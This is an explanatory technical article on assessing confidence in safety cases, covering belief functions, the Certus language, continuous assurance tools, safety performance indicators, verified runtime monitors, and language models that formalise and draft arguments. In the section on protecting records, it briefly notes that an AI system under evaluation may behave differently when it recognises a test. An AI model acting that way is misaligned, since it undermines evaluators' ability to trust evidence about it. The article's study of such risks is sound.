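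The assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities instead of single possibilities. For the hazard list, the masses might be 0.6 on "complete", 0.1 on "incomplete" and 0.3 on the set containing both, which means "could be either". Two measures follow:

belief in A = total mass on sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in "not A"

Here the belief that the list is complete is 0.6 and the plausibility is 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is the uncertainty that the evidence doesn't resolve.

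Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to whatever the two sets have in common. Suppose a second reviewer assigns 0.5 to "complete", 0.2 to "incomplete" and 0.3 to "either":

| First reviewer | Second: complete (0.5) | Second: incomplete (0.2) | Second: either (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (0.6) | Complete: 0.30 | Conflict: 0.12 | Complete: 0.18 |
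| Incomplete (0.1) | Conflict: 0.05 | Incomplete: 0.02 | Incomplete: 0.03 |
| Either (0.3) | Complete: 0.15 | Incomplete: 0.06 | Either: 0.09 |

The products for "complete" add up to 0.63, and those in the two contradictory cells add up to 0.17. The rule discards the contradictory products and divides the rest by 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 so that the masses add up to 1 again. The belief that the list is complete becomes 0.63 / 0.83 = 0.76, and the plausibility becomes 0.87.

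Independence matters because, if the second reviewer had copied the first one's masses, the same calculation would have raised belief from 0.60 to 0.82 without any new evidence.

### What happens when sources disagree

Discarding contradictions can produce absurd results. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and the product of its two masses is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides by the mass that is left, so belief in the tumour becomes 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

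Defenders of the rule can reply that each doctor had unreasonably ruled out the other's diagnosis. If each doctor moves 0.01 from the main diagnosis to "could be any of the three", belief in the tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. This is much more sensible, but a change of one percentage point in each doctor's opinion has reversed the conclusion. An assessor would want to see the amount of conflict as well as the final belief, since a conflict of 0.9999 suggests that at least one source is wrong.

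Other combination rules handle conflicting evidence differently, but they can also hide the conflict. Graydon and Holloway examined a method by Duan and colleagues that uses subjective logic, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory. The example was an airport X-ray machine whose software and timer each protected against excessive radiation. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a proof gave 95% belief in the software and a failed test gave 95% disbelief. The method calculated 49% belief and 49% disbelief in the software, but 90% belief that the machine was safe, because the timer also protected people. Adding a fairly weak code inspection raised belief in the software to 51%. Engineers would normally find out why the test failed, since the cause might be something that neither the proof nor the inspection could detect.

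### Belief functions in a safety argument

A research group in Toulouse has spent about a decade adapting these ideas to safety cases. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, began with a simplified version. They assumed that the evidence in a finished safety case can't be false, so they set disbelief to zero. Each claim then has a confidence g and an uncertainty of 1 − g. If A rests on B alone,

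g(A) = p × g(B)

where p is confidence that B really supports A. If B and C support A independently, and their links to A have strengths p and q,

g(A) = p g(B) + q g(C) − p q g(B) g(C)

With perfect links, confidences of 0.75 and 0.5 give 0.875, the same result as the formula for diverse subclaims. Setting disbelief to zero makes the calculation easy, but it removes the main advantage of belief functions. Every claim then has a plausibility of 1, so plausibility carries no information, and the assessor cannot enter evidence against a claim.

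For subclaims that are all needed, Guiochet and colleagues designed their own rule after trying several in simulations. The rule uses the same weights for the importance of each subclaim and for how much confidence the whole step can provide, so calling a hazard unimportant lowers the highest score the system can get. Suppose claim A needs subclaims B, with a weight of 1, and C, which concerns a minor hazard and has a weight of 0.2. Even if the assessor is certain of both, confidence in A is only the average of the weights, 0.6.

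The group's later work includes disbelief again. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) expresses the connection between subclaims and their parent claim as logical formulas and assigns a mass to each. For a parent A with a single subclaim B, the formulas are "if B is true, A is true" and "if B is false, A is false", and they can have different masses.

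We can try this on the brake's controller. Let B be C7, that the tests exercised everything the controller can do, and let A be C6, that it always responds in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the assessor has 0.9 belief and 0.05 disbelief in C7. The first formula gets a mass of 0.8. The second gets only 0.5, because untested code may still be fast enough. Then

belief in C6 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

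disbelief in C6 = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

and the remaining 0.255 is uncertainty. Most of the doubt about C6 is therefore a lack of evidence, and more testing or a timing analysis might remove it. A single confidence figure of 72% would not distinguish this from a controller known to be slow in a quarter of cases.

An assessor has to supply many numbers to get this extra detail. Experts give their opinions in words, and the method converts these into numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* concedes that such numbers are often a "naive encoding" of what the experts said. Idmessaoud and colleagues also offer a version that uses ranked levels instead of numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose objection is more basic, accept that belief functions may suit the assessment of evidence. But they think the argument steps above the evidence are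 a matter of logic, and that these methods try to judge soundness and strength at the same time.

### Certus replaces formulas with readable rules

Diemert and Weber (2025) present Certus, a small programming language that lets assessors work in words throughout. An assessor labels each piece of evidence with a level such as "low" or "high" and writes a rule for each argument step. The original paper lists seven levels, from "zero" to "certain". By 2026, Certus had nine, from "reject" (surely false) through "uncertain" to "certain".

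Each level is a fuzzy set, so a number can belong to it partly. Confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 belongs fully to "high", and confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 belongs partly. Assessors therefore don't have to decide whether they are 79% or 81% confident.

Diemert and Weber tried the language on part of a safety case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. Three of their rules show what it can express:

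- Inspecting the source code can never give more than "high" confidence that the software behaves correctly, however good the inspection was.
- Refuting a doubt about a claim can't by itself give more than "high" confidence in the claim.
- If confidence that the cruise control has no unknown interactions with other systems is at least "high", confidence in the parent equals confidence that the cruise control behaves well within its known scope. Otherwise, the parent gets the lower of the two.

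An auditor can read the third rule and disagree with it, which is much harder to do with a table of weights. Software also checks every rule against 12 requirements for handling defeaters before calculating anything.

A rule can be easy to read and still combine confidence levels badly. Certus has a built-in shortcut called FUSE, which gives the levels scores from 0 to 6, averages them and rounds down. If confidence that a hazard is under control is "certain" for 19 hazards and "zero" for the twentieth, the average is 5.7, so FUSE returns "very high". The average masks the "zero", a problem that Graydon and Holloway found in other methods. Taking the lowest level would return "zero", but it would also return "high" for 20 hazards that are each "high", however much the doubts about them add up.

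In the cruise control example, Diemert and Weber compared Certus with a Bayesian network for the same part of the case, which gave a confidence of 0.39. They considered this consistent with their own result, though perhaps on the low side. The example doesn't establish that Certus gives correct answers, because nobody knows the right answer and both methods could be wrong.

### Estimated effort for a case of 350 nodes

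Graydon and Holloway doubted that assessors could apply such methods to a full-sized case. One method they studied needs a separate diagram of at least 51 elements for each piece of evidence. In their 2026 analysis, Diemert and Weber estimated the work needed for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian method, the belief-function method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and Certus. They first looked at six published cases, which had 261 to 503 nodes and averaged 370. They then modelled a regular tree of 357 nodes, 132 of them evidence.

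For an argument step with n subclaims, the Bayesian method needs n + 2 settings and the belief-function method needs 2n + 3. In the typical case, Diemert and Weber assumed that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

| Method | Decisions, typical case | Hours, typical case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
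| Belief functions | 735 | 26 | 34 |

These times are modelled rather than measured. Diemert and Weber, who designed Certus, chose the timings by intuition. They allowed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each setting in an argument step. Judging 132 pieces of evidence at five minutes each takes 11 hours, which is most of the total for Certus and for the Bayesian network. Belief functions take about twice as long, mainly because each piece of evidence needs two ratings, one for the decision and one for confidence in it, each taking five minutes in the model. An assessor who has just read a test report might give the second rating in seconds. But five minutes is very short for reading the report itself. At half an hour per judgement, the typical times would be about 136 hours for belief functions and 68 or 69 hours for the other two methods.

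### Has anyone compared the results with what happened?

In 2016, Graydon and Holloway found no study that compared calculated confidence with accidents or failures in service. Two of the 12 methods they reviewed had been tested in some other way. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate their confidence in example arguments on a five-level scale. On average, the method's results differed from a student's by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 levels, depending on the type of argument. When students judged the same argument twice, their two answers differed by almost as much. The method therefore matches students' judgement about as well as any method could, but the students may have been wrong. Cyra and Górski also seem to have used the same answers to tune the method and to test it.

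The other trial was a survey in which Nair and colleagues presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. The Toulouse group also surveyed experts for what they call a preliminary validation in *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*. Such surveys can show that a method appeals to experts, but not that its numbers are right. Diemert and Weber say that Certus still needs studies of its usability and trustworthiness, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried their three labels on a real case.

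Real outcomes are hard to collect because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. A system may also run for years without an accident even though its top claim is false. Claims lower in the argument would be easier to check. If assessors gave 95% confidence to each of 100 claims such as "the controller always responds within 0.1 seconds", about five should turn out to be false. If operating records refuted 15, the assessors were overconfident, and any method that started from their figures would have passed the error on to the top claim.

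## Keeping evidence and argument in step as the system changes and operates

Test results, proofs and confidence figures describe one version of a system under one set of conditions, but the system and its conditions can both change. Suppose the engineers find that the brake's detector often reports people on electric scooters too late, so they retrain it on new images. Before they send the new version to every car, someone has to work out how much of the safety case still applies.

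A program can do much of this if the safety case lists the files behind each claim. After the retraining, it might give these results:

| Record | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 trial demands | C5 (missed pedestrians) | Stale: they tested the old detector |
| Recorded drives on clear roads | C3 (needless braking) | Stale: they tested the old detector |
| Branch coverage report | C7 (controller tests) | Current: the controller's code is the same |
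| Longest measured delay | C6 (controller response) | Current: the controller's code is the same |
| Supplier's safety case | C8 (brake circuits) | Current: the brakes are the same |
| Hazard analysis | C4 (complete hazard list) | Current: nobody has edited the list |

C5 and C3 lose their support, and so do C2 and C1, which depend on them. The program can then replay the recorded demands through the new detector. If the detector misses nobody, C5 regains its support. If it misses one person, the bound on the failure rate is one in 6,300, so C5 stays unsupported.

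A person still has to look at two of the "current" records. If the detector and the controller share a processor, a larger detector could slow the controller down and make the measured 0.08-second delay unreliable. The program would flag that measurement only if someone had linked it to the detector. The hazard analysis may also need revising, because a car that now reacts to scooters might brake hard for one that is overtaking it.

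### Typed links from claims to files

In an ordinary GSN diagram, the circle for a piece of evidence may contain only a report's title, so the reader has to find the report and check its version. A program can get more information from a file in the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an exchange format from the standards body Object Management Group. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *ACCESS* that a SACM file can contain the argument, the definitions of its terms and a record for each outside file. This record gives the outside file's type and location, and can include a short program that checks the file's contents.

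In 2020, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues, in *Checkable Safety Cases*, proposed giving the links types as well. A claim that the developers have reduced the risk from a hazard must point to an entry in the hazard list, and a claim that the design meets a requirement must point to that requirement. A program can then react to changes:

- If someone deletes a hazard, it reports a broken link in the claim about that hazard.
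- If someone adds a hazard, it reports that the argument needs another claim.
- If someone changes a requirement or the design, it marks the old verification result as out of date.

Cârlan and colleagues illustrate these checks with a self-driving car driving through intersections. Free-text claims can remain in the same safety case, but people have to check them.

Engineers can also label the claims themselves and search the labels. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describe AdvoCATE, a NASA tool in which a claim might carry the label "risk(catastrophic, extremely improbable)". They searched part of the safety case for a small unmanned aircraft with this query:

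isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation) | isBelow(isGoal & hasAttribute(regulation))

The search finds every claim labelled "regulation" and everything below it. It returned two fragments of the argument, neither of which had evidence yet. Adding the number of the regulation on approach speeds narrowed the result to one fragment. An assessor of the brake could similarly list every claim that depends on the detector, but the search would leave out any claim that nobody had labelled.

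DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a shared evidence database called RACK in its ARCOS programme, which aimed to speed up software certification. RACK stores requirements, code and test results from different tools in a common format, with a record of what produced each item. An engineer can, for example, search it for every requirement that has no test.

### Rerunning the tools that a change affects

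Links can show that a result is stale, but somebody or something has to produce a new one. The Evidential Tool Bus, which began at the research institute SRI International, runs the tools in the course of checking the argument. Engineers write the argument as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. As Cruanes, Heymans and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Semantics of Datalog for the Evidential Tool Bus*, a condition in a rule can call an outside tool. A rule for the brake might be

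safe(detector, images, report) ← adequate(images), tested(detector, images, report)

The software establishes the claim "tested" by running the test program and storing its report. A second version of the tool bus stores claims in a database and evidence in a separate repository, according to fortiss' *A Tool Support for Continuous Assurance Case Creation*.

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, tried it on a self-parking car with a learned object detector that triggers an emergency brake, so the car closely resembles our example. When a requirement changes, the software always reruns the goals that use the requirements directly. It reruns later goals, such as those for the detector and the path planner, only if the first group produced a different formal specification. If an engineer corrected a spelling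 mistake and the specification stayed the same, the detector's tests wouldn't have to run again.

The published rules have a weakness when the detector is retrained. The detector's goal has the training and test data among its inputs, so new data would trigger it. The goal for testing the whole car in simulation has only the system's location, the specifications and the operating conditions as inputs. If the engineers saved the new detector in the old location and reported only that the data had changed, the rules would not trigger a repeat of the simulation.

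The code that connects the simulation tool has a more serious problem. The tool searches for failures and outputs failing tests and recordings of them. In the published listing, the code saves these files and then adds the claim to the database without checking what the tool found. A run that found collisions would therefore count as support for the claim that the car is safe. Sorokin and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and acknowledge that they did not establish whether individual claims were valid. They also wrote all the rules by hand.

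Other tools regenerate the argument itself. In *Generation and Verification of Executable Assurance Case by Model-based Engineering*, Yan (2021) uses queries to find every state in a robot's design that meets a given condition. For each one, the program writes a claim that the robot can leave that state in the required way, and cites the matching transition as evidence. When an engineer adds a state, the program can add a claim. People still have to write the queries and put the requirements into restricted English.

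Abeywickrama and colleagues use a similar tool for their nuclear inspection robot. Whenever an engineer saves the file of formulas, the tool runs the model checker PRISM, reads the results and rebuilds the argument, with one claim for each formula. An engineer who changed only the model would apparently have to save the formulas again to update the argument. Engineers have to manually link results from the project's other model checker.

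Abeywickrama and colleagues also designed annotations for later stages. A claim can carry a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and an estimate of what it would cost to replace its evidence. If confidence drops below the minimum, the claim reopens, and engineers can use the cost to decide what to redo first. So far, they have built only the part that works before deployment, and people insert the annotations by hand. Rebuilding the argument repeats any error in its formulas, including the faulty one about caution mode.

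### The underwater vehicle

ACCESS, the method of Wei and colleagues, covers the process from the first hazard analysis to checks during operation. Their main case study is an underwater robot that does maintenance in a pond. A safety controller slows the robot near obstacles and takes evasive action if a collision seems likely. The project's software, ACME, follows the links from the safety case, runs the checks stored there and marks any evidence that fails.

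One check reads a spreadsheet about the power supply of the robot's proximity sensor and calculates

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that nothing catches / failure rate of all safety-related parts)

In the published extract, the uncaught faults add up to 8.5 per billion hours: 3 from a diode, 4.5 from an inductor and 1 from a microcontroller. The total failure rate of the safety-related parts is 129, so the metric is 93.4%, which meets the target of 90%. If a redesign meant that memory protection caught only 90% of the microcontroller's faults instead of 99%, the metric would fall to 86.4% and ACME would flag the evidence.

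The engineers could make the check pass again without changing the circuit. The spreadsheet also lists a lamp with a failure rate of 150, which is labelled as not safety-related. Relabelling it as safety-related would raise the total from 129 to 279 and the metric to 93.7%. An engineer therefore has to judge whether the labels are right, even if a program recalculates the metric after every edit.

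Another check confirms that, in the model of the safety controller, the robot slows down when an obstacle is closer than the constant StaticObsHorizDist. It checks only the constant's name, so it would still pass if someone set the value to zero. ACME also sends proofs to the theorem prover Isabelle, and Wei and colleagues show it marking a failed proof that the controller can't get stuck.

For operation, Wei and colleagues added a check that tests every 50 milliseconds whether the sensor's obstacle readings fall within plausible ranges. They used simulated readings because the vehicle was not ready for trials. Before the first reading arrives, the record contains zeros and a time stamp of −1. Zeros are within all the ranges, and the check does not cover the time stamp, so a sensor that never sent anything would pass.

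The check can probably cover only a small part of the safety case at that speed. In a separate test, ACME took 0.1 seconds to evaluate even the smallest collection of models, which had 109 elements. It took 4.1 seconds for 5,689 elements, the most in either of the group's two projects, and ran out of memory on an artificially enlarged collection.

Wei and colleagues also measured effort. Three engineers each applied the method to the same two subsystems, one from the underwater vehicle and one from a rescue robot:

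| Engineer's tools | Power supply (minutes) | Navigation unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents only | 505 | 1,143 |
| Modelling tools without ACME | 262 | 502 |
| ACME | 87 | 105 |

The engineer with text documents couldn't do the two steps that deal with operation. Without those steps, the power supply took 505 minutes with text documents, 185 with modelling tools and 83 with ACME, so the ACME user was about six times as fast as the first engineer and just over twice as fast as the second. But each method had only one user, and differences between the engineers could explain part of the result. The ACME user also spent four minutes on the two steps that include modelling the behaviour and implementing the system, so the figures can hardly cover all that work. The experiment did not measure how many errors each engineer made.

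### Safety performance indicators

The engineers can't test every situation before they release the new detector, so they also need to know how it performs on the road. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. Each consists of a measured quantity, a threshold and a link to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading ones, which give warning before serious harm occurs. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

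Under UL 4600, the developer chooses most of the numbers. The standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, according to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the author of the safety case has to define "safe". For a system that perceives its surroundings, a draft of the standard called for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

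C5 allows one miss in 10,000 demands. The detector's own log omits the people it misses, so an indicator for C5 needs another source of data. Suppose the cars also have radar, and reviewers look at each recording in which the radar tracked something that the detector failed to report within 0.5 seconds. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 demands a day and the reviewers find every miss. All these figures are illustrative.

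If the expected number of misses in a day is m, the probability of at least k is

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) e⁻ᵐ mⁱ / i!

For a detector exactly at its limit, m is 1, and it rises to 2 if the detector's miss rate doubles. The average wait for an alarm is 1/P days.

| Alarm at this many misses in a day | False alarms per year at the limit | Average wait if the miss rate doubles | Average wait if it rises fivefold |
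|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 3 days | 1.1 days |
| 4 | 7 | 7 days | 1.4 days |
| 5 | 1.3 | 19 days | 1.8 days |
| 6 | 0.2 | 60 days | 2.6 days |

A threshold of five seems reasonable if each alarm leads to an expensive investigation. But if the miss rate doubled, the cars would miss an average of 38 pedestrians before the alarm. Adding a weekly threshold of 15 would help a little. By itself, the weekly threshold would give a false alarm about once in three years and detect a doubled rate in 16 days on average, though it would take a week to detect a fivefold rise.

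The result also depends heavily on the reviewers. If the radar reveals only half the misses, a threshold of five would take about nine months to detect a doubled rate. Engineers could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would need to know what share the radar reveals.

A breach of an indicator like this one is a reason to investigate, and perhaps to limit the car's speed in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues also list restricting where the cars may drive and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. They interpret a breach as meaning that the claim is false, which is too strong here because a detector that just satisfies C5 would breach a threshold of five about once a year. They recognise that a claim can also be false without any breach, so they suggest a second layer of indicators that monitor the first. One would raise an alarm if a serious accident happened without a warning from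 any lower-level indicator.

The standard also requires developers to record which version of the system each measurement came from. Suppose a tenth of the cars have the retrained detector, which misses people five times as often as the limit allows, while the old detector is exactly at the limit. The combined count rises only from 1 to 1.4 misses a day, and an alarm set at five misses in a day takes 70 days on average to go off. A separate count for the new version, with an alarm at two misses in a day, takes 11 days on average and gives fewer than two false alarms a year. Developers must also consider whether a software update calls for new indicators. For this update, they might add a separate count of people on scooters.

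### Monitors compiled from formulas

While an indicator describes a fleet over days or weeks, a monitor is a small program inside the car that checks a temporal-logic formula as events happen. One of the brake's formulas requires that, within 0.2 seconds of the detector reporting a pedestrian, braking reach 80% of its maximum and stay there until the car stops. To check this, the monitor only has to store the time of the first report since the car last stood still. It raises an alarm if at least 0.2 seconds have passed since that report and the car is still moving with braking below 80%. The monitor relies on the detector's reports, so it raises no alarm if the detector misses a pedestrian.

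Engineers rarely write such programs by hand. NASA uses the Copilot language. An engineer describes conditions on streams of sensor values, and a compiler turns them into C code. If the compiler has a bug, the monitor may check the wrong condition. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents CopilotVerifier, which proves for each monitor that the compiled code behaves like its specification.

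The verifier first proves that the specification and the C program start with matching values. It then proves that if they match at any moment, after one more step with the same inputs they still match and have raised the same alarms. Together, these two parts establish that they always match. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, the first part takes five small proofs and the second takes 44: 10 about stored values, 30 about staying within the program's memory and four about switching the heating on and off.

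The verifier found several errors in Copilot. In one, a function that returns the sign of a number should have given 0 for zero according to the specification, but the compiled code gave 1. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with verified monitors that warned of dangerous changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Another monitor checks whether an unmanned aircraft is too close to other traffic, and the verifier proved its main condition in less than a second.

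This proof covers the translation from the specification to C code, but it doesn't check that the specification is correct. If an engineer had typed 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2 in the brake's monitor, CopilotVerifier would still prove that the C code correctly implements the 2.0-second wait.

The proof also has a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the verdict to be reliable. Scott and colleagues include the C compiler Clang, the software that interprets its output, and their own translation of Copilot's rules. The verifier examines code that Clang compiled without optimisation, although engineers may install an optimised version. It also assumes that the code responding to an alarm doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory. For arithmetic with decimal fractions, it normally checks only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order.

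The verifier can print every proof goal with an English description for auditors. Scott and colleagues sketch how the goals and their descriptions could become a branch of a safety case. They plan to work with auditors on a form that auditors would find convincing.

### Safety cases for frontier AI models

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and others, proposes using the same methods for the most advanced AI models, combining checkable arguments with safety performance indicators. The developer links each claim to evaluation results and other measurements. When a result crosses its threshold, software identifies the affected claims and notifies the people responsible, who revise the argument or restrict the model. The paper's example is a template for arguing that a model would not give attackers too much help with hacking.

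It is unclear whether any developer maintains a safety case in this way. A good system would have to respond to more than new model versions. If someone finds a better way to prompt a model, it may pass tests that it previously failed, even though its files haven't changed. Old evidence that the model lacked a dangerous ability would then be out of date, but comparing version numbers wouldn't reveal this. Somebody has to repeat the evaluation with the new method and report the result.

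The developer in Barrett and colleagues' example allows five days to update the safety case after detecting a new type of cyberattack. Software could shorten the response by finding the affected claims in seconds, but executives would still have to decide whether to take the model offline.

### Protecting the records

An automatic update is useful only if the records behind it are genuine. Sorokin and colleagues' tool bus identifies its evidence by hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. Changing anything in a file almost certainly changes its hash, and with a good method nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. The brake's test report could include the hashes of the detector, the recordings and the test program. A program could then confirm that the detector in the car is the one the engineers tested.

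A hash alone doesn't show who wrote a report, because anyone who alters the report can calculate a new hash. The test laboratory therefore adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the secret key's owner approved exactly this report, though the report may still be wrong.

Signatures also can't reveal a missing report. An engineer could run the test five times and submit only the run without a miss. To prevent this, the laboratory can register each test before it starts and include the hash of the previous entry in every new one. Removing an entry from the middle would then break the chain. An outside party should keep a copy of the latest hash, since otherwise the laboratory could rebuild the whole chain.

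The best protection against an honest mistake is to repeat the test with the same detector, recordings, software and settings, including the starting value of any random number generator. In *Evidential Tool Bus*, Rushby observes that engineers often connect verification tools with improvised code for a single project, which makes it almost impossible for anyone else to reproduce the results. An aircraft maker may need to revisit a modified design 50 years later. An AI system under evaluation may interfere with the evidence, for example by behaving differently when it recognises a test, so evaluators can't rely on protected files alone.

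### Passing every check with the wrong evidence

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector on every recording the company owns, including the 30,000 trial demands. They repeat the test, and the new detector misses no pedestrians. The hashes match, the signature is valid, the report is one day old and a second laboratory gets the same result. The software marks C5 as supported, and C2 and C1 regain their support. But the detector was trained on the test recordings, so the result is very weak evidence of how well it detects pedestrians who aren't in them. A program can search the training data for exact copies of the test recordings, but it may overlook cropped images or film of the same street crossing from another camera.

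Removing the recordings from the training data would not make the test relevant to current traffic. If the recordings date from before electric scooters became common, the test has no scooter riders in it, even though the engineers retrained the detector because of them. If scooter riders now make up 2% of demands and the retrained detector still misses one in 100 of them, they alone would account for two misses in 10,000 demands, twice what C5 allows.

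## Using language models to translate and review safety cases

The checks described so far need people to write formulas, draft arguments and think of objections. This work is slow and mostly reading and writing, so researchers have tried using language models to translate claims into logic, draft arguments, find defeaters and judge finished cases.

### Translating claims into logic

*Trusta* (2023) pairs a language model with constraint solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of conditions. The model suggests subclaims and translates each one into a formula, and a person corrects the results. A solver then checks each step by searching for a case in which the subclaims are true but the parent claim is false.

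Suppose a model translates the brake's timing claims as d ≤ 0.5 for the detector, c ≤ 0.1 for the controller and t ≤ 0.6 for the two together. The solver rejects the step with a counterexample such as d = 0.3, c = 0.1 and t = 5, because the model omitted t = d + c. An engineer can add the equation in seconds. But if the model also wrote c ≤ 0.01 instead of c ≤ 0.1, the solver would accept the corrected step, because a stricter premise only makes the conclusion easier to prove.

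A model may also translate an ambiguous sentence according to one reading without flagging the ambiguity. Acar and Goldweber (2026) address this problem in *Safe Autoformalization*, pointing out that a formula doesn't have to match the sentence exactly. If engineers use the formula to test a car, it must be at least as strict as the sentence, since otherwise unsafe cars could pass. If they use it as an assumption, it must follow from the sentence.

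Take the sentence "the car brakes for pedestrians" and two possible readings:

- **Touch:** whenever a pedestrian is in the path, braking reaches 80% of its maximum within 0.2 seconds.
- **Hold:** the same, and braking then stays at 80% or more until the car stops.

Every car that satisfies Hold also satisfies Touch, but not the other way round. A solver can establish this without knowing what the original sentence means. It can also write a formula for the difference, Touch ∧ ¬Hold, which describes a car that always brakes hard in time but sometimes lets go before it has stopped. The language model then has to answer two questions:

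- Does a car that lets go early still "brake for pedestrians"? If so, Touch is strict enough for testing.
- Does the sentence guarantee that a car that brakes hard will also hold the brake? If so, engineers can assume Hold.

If the context doesn't settle whether the car may release the brake early, the answer to both questions should be no. Engineers should then test their own car against Hold. But if a supplier promises only that its car "brakes for pedestrians", they should assume no more than Touch, which isn't enough to prove that the car stops in time. They can also ask the supplier whether the brake may release before the car has stopped.

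When there are more than two readings, the software arranges them in a graph from strict to loose and queries the model about the difference at each step. Acar and Goldweber proved that if every "yes" from the model is correct, the chosen formula is safe for its purpose, however poor the other candidates are. A wrong "no" only makes a test stricter, or an assumption weaker, than necessary.

They tried the method on security rules for Amazon's cloud services. Experts judged whether the formula chosen for each of 20 rules was strict enough to enforce:

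| How the formula was chosen | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Questions about differences between candidates | 0 of 20 |
| A model picks the candidate most consistent with the others | 2 of 20 |
| The most common candidate wins | 5 of 20 |
| Questions about each whole formula | 5 of 20, with no formula accepted in another 6 |

The last row suggests that asking about small differences helped, since the model was the same. But all 20 choices being safe still leaves a 95% upper bound of 14% on the rate of unsafe ones. In another 152 cases, a model flagged suspicious choices and people confirmed that three were unsafe. They didn't inspect the rest, so there may have been more. Diemert and Weber's six published safety cases average 144 claims. If a model translated every claim in a safety case of that size, even a rate of three in 152 would produce about three unsafe formulas.

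The software also treats the strictest candidate formulas as strict enough without checking. In ten of the further cases, none was strict enough, and people had to notice this. The paper's worked example may have the same problem. The rule requires a server built on Amazon's Nitro hardware, but the chosen formula, as the model describes it, requires only that the server have some type. A server without Nitro would pass unless the context excluded it. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the candidates, answered the questions and flagged suspicious results, so a single misreading could affect all three stages.

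### Catching a wrong translation

A theorem prover such as Lean or Isabelle can find a mistake in a proof, but it takes the formula as given. As Acar and Goldweber acknowledge, no proof can show that a formula captures an English sentence. A person has to compare the two, and programs can make the comparison easier.

A concrete example is probably the most useful aid. A solver can generate a run that satisfies Touch but not Hold, in which braking reaches 85% after 0.2 seconds and drops to zero after one second, while the car is still moving at 30 km/h. An engineer who can't read temporal logic can immediately tell that this is unacceptable.

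Two people or two different models can also translate the sentence separately. If a solver finds that their formulas aren't equivalent, it can produce a run that satisfies one but not the other. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both translators may have made the same mistake.

Another option is to have a second model translate the formula back into English without seeing the original. A reader who compared "the server has some type" with "the server must be Nitro-based" would probably notice the difference. However, the second model may describe what the formula was probably meant to require instead of what it requires.

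Finally, engineers can check the formula against designs that ought to fail, such as a car with no brakes, one that reacts after two seconds and one that releases the brakes early. If the formula accepts any of them, it is too weak. Mutation testing checks test suites in the same way, and both methods can expose only the kinds of weakness that the chosen faults represent. Requirement templates reduce the number of possible misreadings, but engineers still need to make these comparisons.

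### Drafting arguments

To draft an argument, Trusta gives the model definitions of claims and evidence, several worked examples and a claim to divide into subclaims. In one published example, the claim is that an automated guided vehicle can stop safely when it meets an obstacle. The model's subclaims are that the vehicle detects obstacles accurately, decides to stop in time and has reliable brakes. These are a sensible start, but they omit the floor's grip, much as the first version of our brake's case omitted the road's grip. The model also lists "sensor test reports" as evidence, whether or not any exist.

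The Trusta paper compared drafts from three models, including GPT-4, with 57 fragments of human-written cases. Average similarity in meaning was mostly between 50% and 80%, and 18 fragments matched completely. These results don't establish whether the drafts were sound, because a draft could match a flawed original or differ from it because the draft is better.

Newer systems search for real evidence before drafting an argument. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets mandatory security requirements for products with digital elements. A language model receives a requirement and a description of the product, searches the company's documents repeatedly and drafts an argument from what it finds. The whole system runs locally, so confidential documents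 don't go to an outside service.

They used it to draft 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these drafts, 307 (86%) cited a source. The other 49 may indicate that documents are missing, which would be useful to know before an audit. But the 86% figure doesn't measure whether the cited documents support the claims. The old detector's test report would count as a citation for C5 even after the engineers had retrained the detector.

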